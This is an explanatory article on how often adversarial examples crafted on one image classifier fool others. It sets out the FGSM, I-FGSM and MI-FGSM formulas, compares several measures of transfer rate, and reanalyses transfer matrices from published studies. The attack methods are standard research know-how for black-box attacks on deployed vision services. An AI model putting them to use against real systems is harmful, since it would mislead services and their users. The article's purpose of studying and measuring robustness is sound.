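# How often adversarial examples transfer between image classifiers: measured rates across architectures, training data and training methods

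## What a transfer rate is and how it is computed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. To fool one, the alteration is usually a pattern of pixel changes too faint for a person to notice. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder.

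Adversarial examples made using one classifier often fool others. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cite earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues, which found that models with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same altered image. An attacker who cannot look inside a company's classifier can therefore train or download a substitute, make adversarial examples using that, and send them to the company.

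An attacker makes adversarial examples on a source model (many papers call it the "surrogate") and then gives them to a separate target model, or "victim". The transfer rate is the share of these examples that the target model misclassifies. Researchers compute that share over different sets of images, so a single experiment can yield 58%, 34 percentage points or 45%, depending on the set.

### The models and the images

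Most classifiers in transfer studies are convolutional networks or vision transformers (ViTs). A convolutional network, such as ResNet, VGG or Inception, passes small filters across the whole image, layer after layer. A ViT cuts the image into square patches and uses attention to weigh how much each patch should draw on every other. An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches if each patch is 16 pixels wide.

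Three datasets recur in studies of transfer. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, and researchers often resize them to 224 by 224 pixels.

A classifier's clean error is the share of unaltered images that it misclassifies. It can be below 1% on MNIST but is often around a quarter for ordinary ImageNet classifiers. This difference matters a good deal when computing transfer rates.

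### How an attack changes the image

A digital image usually stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attack may make to any of these values, so a budget of 8/255 allows eight steps up or down. An altered image $x'$ must satisfy $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original and the double bars with the infinity sign denote the largest difference in any one value. Some studies instead limit the overall length of the change (the L2 norm).

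Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes are enough using a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attack moves every value by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of input values. The effect therefore grows with $n$ even though the budget ε stays fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for this to work.

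Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), follows directly:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here $y$ is the true label and $J$ is the source model's loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each input value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases, and the sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. FGSM keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, in one step that moves every value with a non-zero gradient by the maximum allowed amount.

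The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes $T$ small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x$$

The step size is $\alpha$, the subscript $t$ counts the steps, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Many papers set $\alpha = \epsilon / T$, so the steps cannot exceed the budget even without $\Pi_\epsilon$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same as I-FGSM. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes it as I-FGSM with clipping and a random starting point near the original image.

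MI-FGSM adds momentum. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient with an accumulated one, $g$, which starts at zero:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{v_t}{\|v_t\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $v_t$ is the current gradient, $\nabla_x J(x_t, y)$, and the decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight past gradients keep. At $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM, and at $\mu = 1$, the value Dong and colleagues used, all past gradients count equally. The method divides each gradient by its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) because the gradient's size varies a lot between steps.

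The choice of attack changes the transfer rate even when the two models stay the same. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran all three attacks on a ResNet-50 at a budget of 16/255, with ten steps for the iterative ones, and tested the resulting images on a VGG-16. The second column below shows the white-box success rate, which is how often the attack fools the source model.

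| Attack | Error of the source, ResNet-50 | Error of the target, VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% |

I-FGSM fools its source model almost every time but has the lowest transfer rate. Dong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which plain iteration settles into a peculiarity of the source model's loss that other models lack. They say momentum helps carry the image past such spots.

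Attacks also serve as training material. An adversarially trained model learns from adversarial examples, which the training procedure keeps making afresh against the current version of the model. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on MNIST and cut their network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The now usual formulation comes from Madry and colleagues' *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

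$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J_\theta(x', y)$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which maximizes the loss over images $x'$ within the budget. In practice, PGD finds the highest-loss image approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on those images.

### Three measures of transfer

The simplest measure is the target's error rate on all the adversarial images. Wang and colleagues call this the "attack success rate" and compute it by dividing the number of images the target mislabels by the total number of images. An image counts as a success even if the target would have mislabeled it without the attack.

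A second measure subtracts those mistakes. It is the rise of the error over the clean error, in percentage points.

The third restricts the images beforehand. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, take $m$ images that both models classify correctly when clean, and define the transfer from model $C_i$ to model $C_j$ as

$$t_{i,j} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[C_j(A_{C_i}(x_k, y_k)) \neq y_k\big]$$

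where $A_{C_i}(x_k, y_k)$ is the adversarial version of image $k$ made on $C_i$, and the bracket counts 1 if the target gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. They used 1,000 images for each pair of models.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) report figures in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* that show how much the three can differ. One of their attacks, VNI-FGSM, refines MI-FGSM by computing the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current image and correcting it for how much the gradient varies nearby. They made the adversarial examples on undefended source models (those with no protection against attacks) and tested them on 68 undefended ImageNet classifiers. On average, these classifiers misclassified 58.16% of the adversarial images, compared with a clean error of 24.22%.

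The first measure is therefore 58.2%. The second is 58.16 − 24.22, or 33.9 percentage points. The third is that rise divided by the share of images the targets classified correctly before the attack, 33.94 / 75.78, or about 44.8%. On the 5,000 test images in this experiment, the average target misclassifies 1,211 before the attack and 2,908 after it, which is 1,697 additional errors out of the 3,789 images it had classified correctly.

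The 44.8% is a lower bound on the share of the target's correct answers that the attack overturned, because it assumes that the 1,211 images the target already got wrong stay wrong. An attack pushes an image away from what the source model recognizes as the true label, but the same change can accidentally lead a mistaken target to the right answer. This seems to happen with SSAH, a much weaker attack. When it was made on a defended source model, the error of the undefended ImageNet targets was 24.04%, slightly below their clean error. If a tenth of the 1,211 images became correct under VNI-FGSM, the attack must have overturned 1,818 correct answers, not 1,697, and the rate would be 48.0%.

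It also differs from Mahmood and colleagues' measure in not requiring the source model to classify the clean image correctly. Images that the source misclassifies are probably harder than average for the target too, so excluding them would probably lower the figure. The published averages are not enough to check this.

The same conversion for two other results of Fenaux and colleagues, again with undefended source and target models, shows when the choice of measure matters:

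| Attack and dataset | Error under attack | Clean error | Rise | Rise ÷ clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VNI-FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 85.55% | 5.98% | 79.57 points | 84.6% |
| VNI-FGSM, ImageNet | 58.16% | 24.22% | 33.94 points | 44.8% |
| SSAH, ImageNet | 25.86% | 24.22% | 1.64 points | 2.2% |

The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, so the first two rows are not a comparison of the datasets. The measures nearly agree when the targets make few mistakes on clean images. For SSAH on ImageNet, reading the raw error as a transfer rate would imply that one adversarial image in four transfers, but almost all of that error is clean error. Confusingly, Fenaux and colleagues call the raw error "accuracy degradation" and print the rise beside it in parentheses.

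The choice of measure can even change which target ranks as more vulnerable. Suppose an attack raises one target's error from 10% to 40% and another's from 40% to 65%. The second looks more vulnerable by raw error, but the first does by the rise in error (30 points against 25). Dividing the rise by clean accuracy makes the second look more vulnerable again, at 41.7% against 33.3%.

If a model's raw error is nearly constant across very different attacks, it may be misclassifying most of those images even without an attack. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, an adversarially trained target misclassified 40.0% of the images under FGSM, 39.7% under I-FGSM and 40.6% under MI-FGSM. We can't tell whether this explains their results without the model's error on the clean versions of the same images.

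Some studies also filter images by the source model's results. *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (2021) states a definition by Kurakin and colleagues that keeps only the images the source classifies correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked, then counts how many of those fool the target. This corresponds to an attacker who tests each example on the source model and sends only the ones that fool it. Kurakin and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports both this rate and the error on all candidate images. With an attack like I-FGSM, which almost always fools its source, filtering on attack success removes almost no images, but with FGSM in Wang and colleagues' setting it would remove about half.

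Dong and colleagues avoided most of these problems by using 1,000 ImageNet images that all seven of their models classify correctly. Every model therefore has zero clean error on these images, and the three measures are equal. But the images are easier to classify than average, and the rate holds only for images like them.

### Reading a transfer matrix

Studies with several models usually report their results as a transfer matrix, with source models on one axis, target models on the other and a transfer rate in each cell. This one shows Dong and colleagues' results for MI-FGSM and their four normally trained models, at a budget of 16/255. Values are percentages of the 1,000 images.

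| Source ↓ / Target → | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v3 | 100.0* | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |
| Inception v4 | 65.6 | 99.9* | 54.9 | 46.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 69.8 | 62.1 | 99.5* | 50.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 53.6 | 48.9 | 44.7 | 98.5* |

Each row shows how well one source's examples transfer, and each column shows how easily one target is fooled. The starred cells on the diagonal are white-box success rates, which don't measure transfer. The diagonal does measure transfer in Mahmood and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, because they trained a second, independent copy of each model and made the examples on the copy.

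The axes also need checking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) puts the targets in the rows and the sources in the columns, the reverse of the table above. In Mahmood and colleagues' paper, the matrix caption and the main text label the axes in opposite ways, and only the worked examples show that the rows are the sources.

This matters because the matrix need not be symmetric. Examples made on Inception v3 fool Inception v4 48.8% of the time, and the rate in the other direction is 65.6%. On average, Inception v3 is the easiest target in the table (63.0% over the three other sources) and the weakest source (44.1% over the three other targets).

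Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived one reason for such gaps. Treat the target's loss $\ell$ as linear near the image, and let the attacker take a step of length ε (in the L2 norm) along the source model's gradient. The target's loss then rises by

$$\Delta \ell = \epsilon \, \|\nabla_x \ell\|_2 \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The angle is the same whichever model is the source. The other factor, the length of the gradient, belongs to the target alone. If one model's gradient is twice as long as the other's, its loss rises twice as much when it is the target, however well or badly the two gradients line up.

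This formula is only an approximation. Real attacks take several steps over a curved loss, and raising the loss does not always change the label, because a confident target can take a larger increase before it misclassifies. Demontis and colleagues themselves warn against comparing gradient lengths across different learning algorithms. They also found that models whose loss changes less when they are retrained on a fresh sample of data tend to make better sources, an effect the formula leaves out.

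A matrix of raw errors can be lopsided just because the models have different clean errors. If the attack had no effect, every entry in a column would equal that target's clean error, and adversarial examples would appear to transfer better in one direction than the other between any two models whose clean errors differ.

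## The first measurements, from digit classifiers to ImageNet

The earliest transfer matrix has this problem. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared six MNIST classifiers, one of which mislabeled a fifth of clean digits while others made almost no mistakes. The paper introduced the term "adversarial examples", although researchers had been fooling linear spam filters since 2004 (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*).

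### Six digit classifiers

None of the six classifiers is convolutional. Three are linear, meaning they score each digit by a weighted sum of the pixels. These three differ only in weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small during training. Two are neural networks with two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each. The sixth is a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input.

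The attack looks for the smallest change $r$ that makes the source model output some wrong label $l$. It minimizes

$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x + r,\, l)$$

while keeping all pixels between 0 and 1. A larger $c$ favours a smaller change, and the attack searches for a value at which the source still outputs $l$. Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of the change as the root mean square over the 784 pixels, which they called the distortion.

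The table gives the percentage of altered training images that each target mislabels, including those it also mislabels without the alteration. The bottom rows show the error on clean images and on images with random (Gaussian) noise.

| Source ↓ / Target → | Linear, light decay | Linear, medium decay | Linear, heavy decay | Network, 100 units | Network, 200 units | Autoencoder | Distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
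| Linear, light decay | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium decay | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| Linear, heavy decay | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
| Network, 100 units | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
| Network, 200 units | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |
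| Clean images | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Noise | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Stronger noise | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

Some of these cells show no measurable transfer. The linear classifier with heavy decay mislabels 21.1% of the examples made on the smaller network, but it also mislabels 21.2% of clean images. Transfer to the two networks is easier to judge because they make no errors on the clean training images. Examples made on the heavy-decay classifier fool them almost half the time at a distortion of 0.14, while random noise more than twice that size fools them at most 5% of the time. The errors therefore depend much more on the direction of the change than on its size.

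Small differences in the table mean little. Almost all the rates are within 0.1 percentage points of a multiple of 1/256 (3.9% is 10 in 256, and 87.1% is 223 in 256), which suggests that Szegedy and colleagues computed them on a few hundred images. With 256 images, a rate of 20% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Sampling error of that size would explain why weak noise appears to lower the error of two of the linear classifiers.

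The ranking of the sources is also hard to interpret. The heavy-decay and medium-decay classifiers have average transfer rates of 55.5% and 39.1% across the five other models, while the remaining sources stay below 20%. But their examples also have the largest distortions, because the attack searches for the smallest change that fools the source, and these two are hard to fool. Their higher rates may be due to the classifiers themselves or just to the larger changes.

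### Five learning methods

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, removed part of this ambiguity by making most of the perturbations about equally large. They used five learning methods and trained one MNIST classifier with each:

- a convolutional neural network
- logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its weighted sums into probabilities
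- a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples
- a decision tree, which applies a series of threshold tests to single pixels
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image

A sixth target took a majority vote of the five.

The attack on the neural network, logistic regression and a smoothed version of the nearest-neighbour classifier was FGSM, with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64/255. The attack on the SVM moved each image at right angles to the boundary around its class. A decision tree has no gradient, so the attack on it searched for a nearby branch that ends in another label and changed only the pixels tested on the path to that label.

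The average change was 11.5% in the L1 norm for the first four methods and 1.05% for the decision tree. If the 11.5% is a share of the largest possible change, it is consistent with the FGSM budget of 0.25. Moving every pixel by that much would give 25%, but much of an MNIST image is already black and can't get any darker.

Logistic regression was the strongest source that Papernot and colleagues singled out. The SVM misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial examples crafted on it, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. These examples transferred better than the neural network's to every kind of target except neural networks. The SVM result is perhaps unsurprising, since logistic regression and the SVM are both linear classifiers over the same pixels. Demontis and colleagues later identified the source model's complexity as a main influence on transfer, which fits the high transfer rates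 from a model as simple as logistic regression.

The decision tree was the most vulnerable, with error rates between 47.20% and 89.29% depending on which model the examples were made on. The neural network was the least vulnerable, at 0.82% to 38.27%, and the nearest-neighbour classifier was also resistant. If these ranges include a model's error on its own examples, the top of either range may be a white-box result. Majority voting gave limited protection and was wrong on 44.14% of the examples made on logistic regression.

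It is unclear how much of the tree's error is due to transfer. Shifting many pixels by 0.25 at once, in any direction, could flip many of its threshold tests, and Papernot and colleagues report no noise control that would separate this effect from transfer. Examples made on the tree can't be compared with the others, because their changes are about a tenth of the size. The paper's formula also counts images on which the target's label changes, while its matrix counts images that the target gets wrong, so an image that was already misclassified can count in the matrix but not in the formula.

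Like Szegedy and colleagues, Papernot and colleagues found transfer between models trained on separate parts of MNIST. Papernot and colleagues also fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

### Five ImageNet networks

Handwritten digits are easy to classify, so it was unclear whether the results would carry over to large models and photographs. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested this with five downloaded, pretrained convolutional networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. These networks misclassify between 25% and 32% of the unmodified images in the full ImageNet validation set. Liu and colleagues chose 100 validation images at random from those that all five networks classify correctly, so the three measures of transfer are equal, as they are for Dong and colleagues' images.

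Liu and colleagues' main attack lowers the source model's probability for the true label over 100 steps, using Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts its step sizes. They set no fixed limit on the size of the change but controlled it through the optimizer's learning rate. They reported the size as root mean square deviation (RMSD), the same distortion measure that Szegedy and colleagues used, but with pixel values from 0 to 255. The RMSD averages 22.5 to 23.8 for the single-source attacks below.

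Liu and colleagues reported the target's accuracy on the adversarial images. The table shows 100 minus that accuracy, which is the percentage of the images that the target misclassifies.

| Source ↓ / Target → | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 | 100 | 87 | 82 | 81 | 89 |
| ResNet-101 | 81 | 100 | 79 | 79 | 88 |
| ResNet-50 | 77 | 80 | 100 | 79 | 82 |
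| VGG-16 | 78 | 83 | 83 | 100 | 95 |
| GoogLeNet | 61 | 62 | 66 | 81 | 100 |
| The other four models together (RMSD about 17) | 100 | 99 | 98 | 94 | 95 |
| Random noise (RMSD 23.6) | 16.9 | 14.5 | 21.7 | 26.4 | 33.2 |

With one source model, the transfer rate averages about 80%. The noise row, measured on 100 random versions of each image, shows that most of this is a real effect of the attack. GoogLeNet has the highest average over the four single sources, 88.5%, but random noise alone fools it a third of the time. Subtracting the noise error leaves 55 points, about the same as for ResNet-50 and below ResNet-101's 64. The effects of noise and adversarial changes may not simply add, but GoogLeNet's high rate is at least partly due to a weakness to any large change.

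Liu and colleagues also concluded that examples made on one ResNet do not necessarily transfer better to another ResNet than examples made on a different architecture. They pointed out that VGG-16's examples fool ResNet-50 more often than the deeper ResNets' examples do. The rates are 83% for VGG-16, 82% for ResNet-152 and 79% for ResNet-101, but with 100 images, each has a standard error of about 4 points. These results rule out a large advantage for the ResNets as sources against ResNet-50, but not a small one.

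The size of the change had a much larger effect. With a lower learning rate, the attack still fooled its source model on all 100 images, at an RMSD of only 1.2 to 1.6, but the transfer rate fell to between 0% and 16%, with an average of 8%. More distortion didn't always help an individual image transfer. As Liu and colleagues moved one image along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152's prediction went from right to wrong and back several times.

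Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer because different models learn similar weights, so a change aligned with one model's weights also affects the others. Liu and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients of each pair of networks and found average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04. They called the gradients almost orthogonal and took this as evidence against that explanation.

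The cosines are small but well above chance. Two random directions in an image of 224 by 224 pixels typically have a cosine of about 0.0026 in size, and the average over many pairs is close to zero. In the linear formula of Demontis and colleagues, a cosine of 0.02 means that a step along the source's gradient raises the target's loss by a fiftieth as much as an equal step along the target's own gradient. That fits the poor transfer of small changes, but it can't explain the 80% at large distortions, where the linear approximation breaks down.

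Attacking several models at once raised the transfer rate further. Liu and colleagues averaged the output probabilities of four networks, made examples against that average, and tested them on the fifth. The fifth network misclassified 94% to 100% of them, even though the distortion was about a quarter smaller than with one source. They reasoned that an image that fools several models probably exploits something other models share.

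The gain varied by target. Liu and colleagues state that single-source attacks always left the target with at least 12% accuracy, but their table lists 5% for VGG-16's examples on GoogLeNet. For that target, the four-model attack only equals the best single source, though it changes the images less. The repeated steps also seem to matter, since a one-step version of the four-model attack reached only 77% to 81% on the fifth network at a similar distortion.

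In other tests, targeted examples, made on a single model to produce a wrong label chosen by the attacker, almost never produced that label on other models. Most of the untargeted examples fooled the commercial service Clarifai.

### Limits of the early designs

Each of the three matrices compares five or six models, with one trained copy of each. Two copies of the same architecture can differ because of their random starting weights, so a gap between VGG-16 and a ResNet might come from the architectures or just from the training runs. Telling these apart would require several copies of each model. Liu and colleagues' networks also came from different public releases, so any differences in training are mixed with the differences in architecture.

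The perturbations were large by later standards. On a scale from 0 to 255, Szegedy and colleagues' distortions ranged from about 15 to 36, and Papernot and colleagues let FGSM change each pixel by 64. An attack with the now common limit of 16/255 per pixel can't have an RMSD above 16, whereas the RMSD in Liu and colleagues' single-source experiments was 23. Their transfer rate fell from 80% to 8% between their two settings, so the higher rate is little guide to transfer at smaller limits.

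The images were also easy to classify. A linear model can get more than 90% of MNIST digits right, and Liu and colleagues kept only photographs that five networks all classified correctly. Their rates may therefore understate transfer on ordinary photographs.

Finally, the attack often changed along with the source model. Szegedy and colleagues' method changed images more when the source model was harder to fool, and Papernot and colleagues needed separate procedures for the SVM and the decision tree. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) criticizes the early studies for not considering how the attack's properties affect transfer.

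## Experiments that vary the attack: perturbation budget and number of iterations

Later studies kept the source and target models fixed and changed one attack setting at a time, most often the perturbation budget or the number of attack steps.

### Raising the budget

Dong and colleagues raised the perturbation budget from 1/255 to 40/255, generating adversarial examples on Inception v3 and testing them on ResNet-152. ResNet-152 classifies all their clean images correctly, so its error rate starts at zero. The error rate rises roughly linearly with the budget under FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, and fastest under MI-FGSM. Under FGSM, it reaches 25.3% at 16/255, or about 1.6 percentage points for each 1/255 of budget.

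On the source model, Inception v3, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM soon succeed on every image, while FGSM's success rate falls at large budgets. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, which no longer describes the loss well after a long step. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues found that their source model's error rate under FGSM was between 63% and 69% for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255.

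A large perturbation budget mainly helps fool the target, because a smaller one already fools the source almost as often. Kurakin and colleagues compared budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, using two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights as source and target. Doubling the budget added less than 1% to the number of images that fooled the source, but more than 20% to the number that also fooled the target.

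Dong and colleagues fixed the step size of their iterative attacks at 1/255, so an attack with a budget of 40/255 also took many more steps than one with a budget of 4/255. Their iterative curves therefore show the combined effect of the budget and the number of steps. The FGSM curve shows the effect of the budget alone, because FGSM always takes one step.

A transfer rate that rises linearly with the perturbation budget must level off as it approaches 100%. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports rates at two budgets that show this slowing. The study used 5,000 ImageNet images that all four of its convolutional networks classify correctly. The table gives the percentage of adversarial images that each target misclassifies at 8/255 and 16/255.

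| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 53.9 → 79.6 | 50.7 → 72.7 | 28.0 → 43.6 | 12.7 → 21.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 67.2 → 85.7 | 59.9 → 78.1 | 39.4 → 55.8 | 17.3 → 31.4 |
| DI | 91.6 → 99.0 | 92.6 → 99.1 | 46.4 → 69.8 | 20.7 → 36.9 |
| CDA | 45.4 → 99.2 | 69.4 → 99.2 | 34.4 → 97.8 | 15.9 → 82.1 |

DI randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. The first three attacks use ResNet-50 as the source. CDA trains a separate network against ResNet-152 to produce the whole perturbation in one pass.

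For PGD, doubling the budget raises the error rate by a smaller proportion when the rate is already high. After subtracting the 5.3% of clean images that the ViT misclassifies, its error under PGD slightly more than doubles, from 7.4 to 15.9 points. On DenseNet-121 the error grows by only about half. DI is already near the maximum on DenseNet-121 and gains 7 points there, compared with 23 on Inception v3.

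CDA doesn't fit this pattern. It is weaker than PGD on DenseNet-121 at 8/255 and much stronger at 16/255. Zhao and colleagues describe the results at the two budgets as consistent, but this ranking reverses, so a comparison of attacks at one budget may not hold at another.

### One large step against many small ones

Kurakin and colleagues found that I-FGSM examples transfer less well than FGSM examples, even though I-FGSM follows the source model's loss more closely. They used two copies of Inception v3, a third Inception v3 with a different activation function, and Inception v4. At a budget of 16/255, I-FGSM took 20 steps of 1/255 each.

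They also ran an iterative least-likely-class attack, which pushes the image towards the label to which the source model assigns the lowest probability. They counted any wrong label as a success, so the result is still an untargeted rate. The table averages their figures over the four sources and the twelve pairs of different models.

| Attack | Error of the source | Error of the target, all images | Error of the target, only images that fooled the source |
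| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 66% | 51% | 54% |
| I-FGSM | 76% | 46% | 39% |
| Iterative least-likely class | over 99% | 31% | 12% |

The attacks rank in opposite orders on the source and the target. But FGSM's lead over I-FGSM on the target depends heavily on which images are counted. Counting all images, instead of only those that fooled the source, reduces the lead from 15 points to 5. For transfer from one copy of Inception v3 to the other, the same change reduces it from 10 points to 1.

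Selection probably explains much of this. FGSM fails on many images, and those on which it succeeds are likely to be easier to attack on other models too. Counting only successful attacks therefore gives FGSM an easier set of images than I-FGSM. The rates in the middle column include images that the model would misclassify even without an attack. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean ImageNet images, so most of the least-likely-class attack's 31% is probably not due to the attack.

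*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) found the same pattern when counting all adversarial images, including those that failed to fool the source model. It tested 18 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. FGSM transferred at least as well as I-FGSM overall, and I-FGSM transferred better with fewer iterations. The I-FGSM budgets were large, from 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 26/255 to 77/255).

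The difference between FGSM and I-FGSM still appears in recent tests. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, VGG-16 misclassifies 54.6% of the FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 and 36.5% of the I-FGSM examples. All six other undefended targets also misclassify fewer of the I-FGSM examples.

In the results of Dong and colleagues at a perturbation budget of 16/255, FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM for ten of the twelve pairs of normally trained models. But I-FGSM does better by 3 and 5 points for the other two pairs, which both have Inception v3 as the target.

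Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, argue that the usual measure understates the strength of iterative attacks. They report that stronger attacks transfer better when success means pushing the true label out of the target's *k* highest-ranked labels. The older figures of Kurakin and colleagues don't support this for *k* = 5. On average, FGSM pushes the true label out of the target's top five for 26% of all images, and I-FGSM does so for 17%. The claim could still hold for larger *k*, or for iterative attacks stronger than their I-FGSM, which left the source model correct on about a quarter of the images.

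### Why more steps can reduce transfer

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source's particular weights, but they did not test this. Dong and colleagues provided some evidence by varying the number of steps from 1 to 10 at a fixed budget of 16/255. With one full-sized step, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are identical to FGSM, so all three have the same transfer rate, which is 28.2% from Inception v3 to Inception v4. After ten steps, the rate is 22.8% for I-FGSM and 48.8% for MI-FGSM.

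Their experiments with several source models are stronger evidence. They averaged the logits (a model's raw scores for each label) of three networks, attacked the average, and tested the images on a fourth. I-FGSM now beat FGSM on every held-out target. The gap was largest on Inception v3, where the transfer rate was 72.1% for I-FGSM and 45.7% for FGSM, and smallest on ResNet-152, where it was 43.5% for I-FGSM and 35.9% for FGSM. The overfitting explanation predicts this result, because a perturbation that has to fool three models can rely less on the peculiarities of any one.

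The attacks also differ in how much of the budget they use. FGSM moves almost every value by the full 16/255. I-FGSM with ten steps of 1.6/255 moves a value that far only if all ten steps go in the same direction, because any reversal cancels an earlier step. Dong and colleagues found that successive steps point in more similar directions under MI-FGSM than under I-FGSM, and suggested that the resulting larger perturbations may also help transfer.

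The image-quality scores of Zhao and colleagues make it possible to estimate the size of this effect. They report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on the average squared change:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{255}{\text{RMSD}}\right)$$

At a budget of 16/255, the average PSNR is 28.1 for PGD, 24.9 for MI-FGSM and 28.0 for DI. If the maximum pixel value is 255, these convert to roughly 10.0, 14.6 and 10.2 in RMSD, the distortion measure that Liu and colleagues reported. MI-FGSM changes the image almost 50% more than PGD does under the same budget, and some of its advantage may come from this larger distortion.

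Perturbation size can't fully explain the differences in transfer rates, because DI changes the image about as much as PGD does but fools DenseNet-121 on 99.0% of the images, compared with 79.6% for PGD. Measuring how much of the difference between FGSM and I-FGSM is due to overfitting would require comparing them at equal RMSD as well as at an equal limit per pixel.

### Adding momentum or random transformations

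Momentum removes the disadvantage of taking ten steps instead of one: MI-FGSM's rate on VGG-16, 57.9%, is slightly above FGSM's. In the same benchmark by Wang and colleagues, other attacks that modify the gradient go much further:

| Attack | What it adds | Error of the target, VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NI-FGSM | Computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current image | 66.5% |
| VMI-FGSM | Corrects the gradient using its variation nearby | 70.8% |
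| EMI-FGSM | Averages gradients at several points along the previous direction | 84.7% |
| RAP | Looks for images that stay misclassified under a further, opposing change | 87.8% |

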